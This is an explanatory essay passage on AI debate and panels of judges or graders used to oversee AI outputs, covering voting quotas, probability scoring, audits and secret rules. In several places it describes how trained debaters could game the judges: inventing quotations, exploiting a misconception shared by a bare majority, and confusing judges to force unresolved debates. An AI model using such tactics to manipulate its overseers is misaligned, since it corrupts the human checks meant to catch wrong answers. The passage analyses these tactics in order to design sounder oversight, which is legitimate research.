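Using a verdict to choose an answer can conflict with using it to reward honest debating. Suppose a judge is 80% sure that the first debater's answer is right but catches that debater inventing a quotation. Ruling for the first debater is more likely to select the right answer, but it rewards the invention. Ruling for the second discourages invented quotations but has an 80% chance of selecting the wrong answer. Bowman mentions that a judge who notices a consultant being misleading might deliberately rule against them. A judge can have this reason to vote against their own belief even when judging alone, so it doesn't depend on being pivotal.

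Michael and colleagues asked their judges only to decide which answer was right, because an honest debater might make a mistake that looked like a lie. The judges still tended to rule strongly against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. This sometimes misled them. In 8% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it.

Researchers have argued on an internet forum about whether judges should rule for the side they believe. The opening post gave the example of a judge who can add only two numbers but wants the sum of a long list. One debater is supposed to state a total for each half of the list, and the other is supposed to dispute one of these totals. They keep halving the disputed part until only two numbers remain, which the judge can add. With 1,024 numbers, this takes nine halvings.

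The post argued that an honest judge wouldn't teach debaters to do this. A judge who distrusts the debaters can check only one small sum among their many claims, which isn't enough to establish the total. If the judge instead trusts the debater who chose an answer first, because that debater could pick the right one, the second debater's objections will make little difference. Even a proven mistake might look like a slip that doesn't affect the answer. Early in training, when both debaters argue badly, an error by one is also weak evidence that the other is right.

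Two simple alternatives also have problems. If the judge treats every unanswered claim as true, the debater who speaks last has an advantage. If the first debater to make a provably false statement loses, both debaters are safer saying as little as possible, so neither will volunteer the intermediate totals.

One reply proposed that the judge should assume the debaters could have defended any unchallenged claim for all the remaining rounds. If the debaters disagree about part of an argument, they hold a shorter debate on that part, and its result decides the whole debate. This gives debaters a reason to challenge false claims and to make only claims they can defend. It remained an open question how much a judge can infer from knowing that a claim would survive a debate of a given length.

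In another reply, a commenter defended honest judging, suggesting that developers could first train an inexperienced debater on human debates and assign the two sides of a yes-or-no question so that the judge has no reason to trust either speaker in advance. The original poster agreed that assigning sides greatly reduced the problem. Michael and colleagues assigned sides in their experiments, as did Kenton and colleagues in their main ones.

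A panel could also separate choosing an answer from rewarding the debaters by asking each judge which answer is more likely and whether either debater argued misleadingly. The first question would decide the answer, and both would affect the rewards. The mathematical framework in Kovařík and Carey (2019), *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, allows this. In its basic version, the debater with the higher reward also supplies the answer, but in an extension a separate rule chooses the answer and may ignore suspicious debates. Without this separation, some judges might vote for the more likely answer and others might vote to punish a lie, so the vote count would no longer reflect the strength of the evidence.

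### Aiming at the marginal judge

If a majority vote decides a debater's reward, the debater has no reason to convince more than a bare majority of the judges, which is three on a panel of five. If we rank the five judges by how easily the debater's argument would persuade them, the third is the marginal judge.

Suppose a debater can choose between two arguments. The first has an independent 80% chance of persuading each of five judges, so it wins 94% of debates. The second exploits a misconception that three judges share. It always persuades those three and never the other two, so it always wins. Training on majority verdicts would favour the second argument, even though it persuades only 60% of the judges.

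Rewarding debaters by the average vote or the judges' average confidence would favour the first argument. So would basing the reward on one randomly drawn judge's vote, which gives the same expected reward as the average vote. Under these methods, debaters would still have an incentive to exploit a weakness that all the judges share. Choosing the judges after the debate would make it harder to target particular judges, but debaters could still learn which mistakes are common among them.

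A higher quota changes how many judges each debater has to persuade. If a panel of five needs four votes to accept a claim, the claim's defender has to persuade four judges, but its opponent needs only two. This suits a panel trying to avoid accepting false claims, but it also makes the panel easier to talk out of a true one. The panel could instead require four votes for either side and leave other debates unresolved. If the judges were 80% accurate and independent, they would resolve 74% of debates and be right in 99% of those. Under simple majority, they would resolve every debate and be right in 94%. But with the four-vote rule, a debater who expects to lose could aim for an unresolved debate by confusing just two judges. Leaving debates unresolved therefore works best if the debater who caused the confusion doesn't benefit from it.

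### Where to put the costs of errors

For a developer who considers wrong acceptances especially harmful, raising a panel's quota is usually better than telling each grader to be strict.

Suppose five graders are each 80% accurate on both correct and wrong answers, with independent errors. Half of all answers are correct, and accepting a wrong one is nine times as bad as rejecting a correct one, so the panel should accept an answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be correct. If the developer tells each grader to approve an answer only when more than 90% sure it is correct, no grader will ever approve one, because a grader's own examination can make it at most 80% sure. The panel will therefore reject every answer, however many approvals it requires.

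The developer could instead ask each grader which verdict is more likely and account for the losses from each kind of error when setting the quota. An answer with three approvals out of five is 80% likely to be correct, and one with four is 98.5% likely. Only 98.5% is above the threshold, so the best quota is four. The table shows the results for 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, counting one unit of loss for each correct answer rejected and nine for each wrong answer accepted.

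| Instruction to graders | Quota | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only if over 90% sure | any | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Choose the likelier verdict | 3 | 942 | 58 | 579 |
| Choose the likelier verdict | 4 | 737 | 7 | 323 |
| Choose the likelier verdict | 5 | 328 | 0.3 | 675 |

With a quota of four votes out of five, the panel accepts 74% of correct answers and 0.7% of wrong ones. The strict instruction fails because it requires each grader's evidence to meet the developer's standard of proof on its own, although the panel's verdict can combine evidence from all five examinations.

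Real graders are sometimes more than 90% sure that an answer is correct, so they would still approve some answers under the strict instruction. Suppose the scores they give answers are normally distributed, as in the earlier example, and they are again 80% accurate when they choose the likelier verdict. Under the strict instruction, each would approve 32% of correct answers and 1.6% of wrong ones. A quota of four would then account for the harm of wrong acceptances a second time, and the panel would accept only 4% of correct answers. Lowering the quota to two is the best remedy, but the loss is still about 507 units, compared with 323 for the plain question and a quota of four.

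Graders' rewards have to match this arrangement. If the developer rewards individual accuracy, each grader should report the likelier verdict, as intended. A reward based on the panel's verdict has the same effect if it penalizes a wrong acceptance nine times as heavily as a wrong rejection, because truthful voting then passes the quota test. But if it penalizes both errors equally, a grader who saw "wrong" should approve the answer under a quota of four, which weakens the protection the quota was meant to provide. That grader's vote changes the verdict only when three of the other four approve, and the answer is then 80% likely to be correct.

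The figures also depend on graders making errors independently. Suppose that one wrong answer in ten contains a mistake that 70% of graders miss, and that graders do slightly better on the other wrong answers, so their average accuracy is still 80%. With a quota of four, the panel would accept 55 of the 1,000 wrong answers instead of 7, and the loss would rise from 323 to 754. Four would remain the best quota, because a panel that required unanimity would still accept 17 wrong answers and would reject far more correct ones. Once the developer has chosen the right quota, it can reduce the loss further only by using better evidence or graders who make different mistakes.

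### Asking for probabilities

A vote doesn't show how sure a grader is. The developer could ask for a probability instead, score it against the right answer on a sample of audited items, and combine the reports outside the panel. Michael and colleagues scored their judges in a similar way. A judge who gave the right answer a probability of $p$ after continuing the debate $t$ times received

$$\log_2 p-0.05t.$$

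The first term is the logarithmic scoring rule again, now applied to the right answer instead of a colleague's report, so graders do best by reporting their real probabilities. A grader who is 80% sure expects a score of −0.72 from reporting 80% and −0.92 from reporting 95%. The second term discouraged judges from prolonging a debate when they were learning little from it.

These scores don't depend on the other graders or on the panel's verdict, so a grader who cares only about their score has no reason to consider whether their report will be pivotal. Unlike peer-based payments, the scores also don't reward graders for making the same mistake, as long as the audit establishes the truth.

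To combine the reports, let $r_i$ be grader $i$'s probability that the answer is correct, and let $\pi$ again be the prior. If the graders' errors are independent, the combined odds are

$$\left(\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)^{1-n}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r_i}{1-r_i}.$$

Every report already includes the prior, so the first factor keeps it from being counted $n$ times. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time and two graders learn nothing from examining an answer. Both should report 90%. Multiplying their odds would give 81 to 1, but the correction reduces this to 9 to 1, the same as the prior.

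The developer can then accept the answer if the combined probability exceeds 90%, without telling the graders about the costs. Suppose the prior is even and five graders report 95%, 95%, 60%, 40% and 40%. Only three of them would vote to approve, so a panel that requires four approvals would reject the answer. But the combined probability is 99.6%, because the two confident reports far outweigh the others.

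This calculation is reliable only if the reported confidence levels are accurate. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. A developer who requires a 90% chance that an answer is correct should have rejected an answer based on one such judgement, but would have accepted it if they took the report literally. The developer can use audits to measure how often reports at each confidence level are right, and adjust the reports to match. Correlated errors need a further correction, because multiplying nine reports as if they were independent would produce far too much confidence if they contain only two votes' worth of information.

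Audits can be expensive. An 80%-accurate grader scores about 0.28 points more per audited item than one who reports 50% on everything. If the developer audits one item in twenty, that advantage averages only 0.014 points per item, so each point has to be worth 20 times as much to justify the same effort. Low audit rates also weaken the penalty for exaggeration. A grader who is 80% sure but badly wants the panel to accept an answer could report 99%. This would lower their expected score by 0.62 points on an audited item, but by only 0.03 points per item on average at the same audit rate.

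Audits are also possible only where somebody can establish the truth, and the developer may need a panel for other questions. Bowman's programme would train judges on questions with known answers and then use them in harder and less familiar fields, but he calls it a "big open question" whether their skill would carry over. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends an audit before using debate to label a new kind of training data. The audit should test whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge, and whether the judge uses the critic's message as a prompt to check the work or simply believes it.

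Probability reports are likely the best option when the developer has a steady supply of audited items that resemble the real ones. Otherwise, the developer can use plain votes with a well-chosen quota, which requires less information but still takes some known answers to estimate the graders' accuracy.

### Concealing the rule

A developer could also keep the quota secret, or not tell graders that they are on a panel. A grader who doesn't know the voting rule can't work out exactly when their vote would be pivotal. This takes almost no effort, and many panels of language models already work this way.

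Hiding the quota can lead even a strategic grader to vote truthfully. Consider again the five 80%-accurate graders, and suppose that one of them wants the panel to be right and regards both kinds of error as equally bad. After seeing "wrong", this grader should vote "wrong" if the quota is three but "correct" if it is four. If the grader knows only that the quota is three or four, voting "correct" is better only if four is more than 60% likely.

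The rule may be hard to keep secret, however. Experienced graders can infer it from past verdicts, and a model trained on the panel's verdicts can adapt to it without anyone describing it. Debaters trained against the same panel would also learn how many judges they need to persuade. Secrecy is also a problem when the verdict matters to outsiders, because they can't check whether the rule was suitable or whether the developer followed it.

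Even perfect secrecy only encourages graders to vote as if they were deciding alone. If they know that 90% of answers are correct, they may sincerely vote to approve everything, as with the chemistry graders. The developer would still have to ask graders what their examination of the answer suggested, apart from the prior, and choose a quota that takes the prior into account.

### Checking close votes

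The developer could send close cases to a more reliable and expensive check, such as an expert or a full set of tests. The table shows how much a perfect check would save with the five graders and the quota of four, using the same losses as before.

| Approvals | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Panel's verdict | Average loss avoided per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 205 | reject | 0.20 |
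| 3 | 205 | 51 | reject | 0.80 |
| 4 | 410 | 6 | accept | 0.14 |
| 5 | 328 | 0.3 | accept | 0.01 |

The best answers to check are the 256 that fall one vote short. Four out of five of them are correct, and the panel rejects them only because a wrong acceptance is nine times as bad as a wrong rejection. Checking them reduces the total loss from 323 units to 118. Checking answers accepted by a single vote helps less, even though each error there does more harm, because so few of them are wrong.

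Checking some answers changes the cases in which a vote matters. Suppose the developer checks every answer that gets exactly three approvals. If two other graders approve an answer, a "correct" vote sends it to a check instead of immediate rejection. If three others approve it, a "wrong" vote sends it to a check instead of immediate acceptance. In this example, graders who share the developer's view of the costs still do best to vote truthfully, assuming that the checks are always right and cost the graders nothing. With other quotas or costs, the developer would have to repeat the calculation.

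The method does little about mistakes that most graders share, because they often produce a clear majority, as they did in Shu's panel of code graders. In the example where 70% of graders miss the mistake in one in ten wrong answers, the panel would still accept 55 wrong answers after the developer checked every case that fell one vote short.

By checking a random sample of a few hundred accepted answers, the developer could discover that the panel was much less reliable than its margins suggested. With the shared blind spot, about seven in every hundred accepted answers would be wrong, compared with about one in a hundred if the graders' errors were independent. Correcting the blind spot would require different graders or a different kind of evidence.
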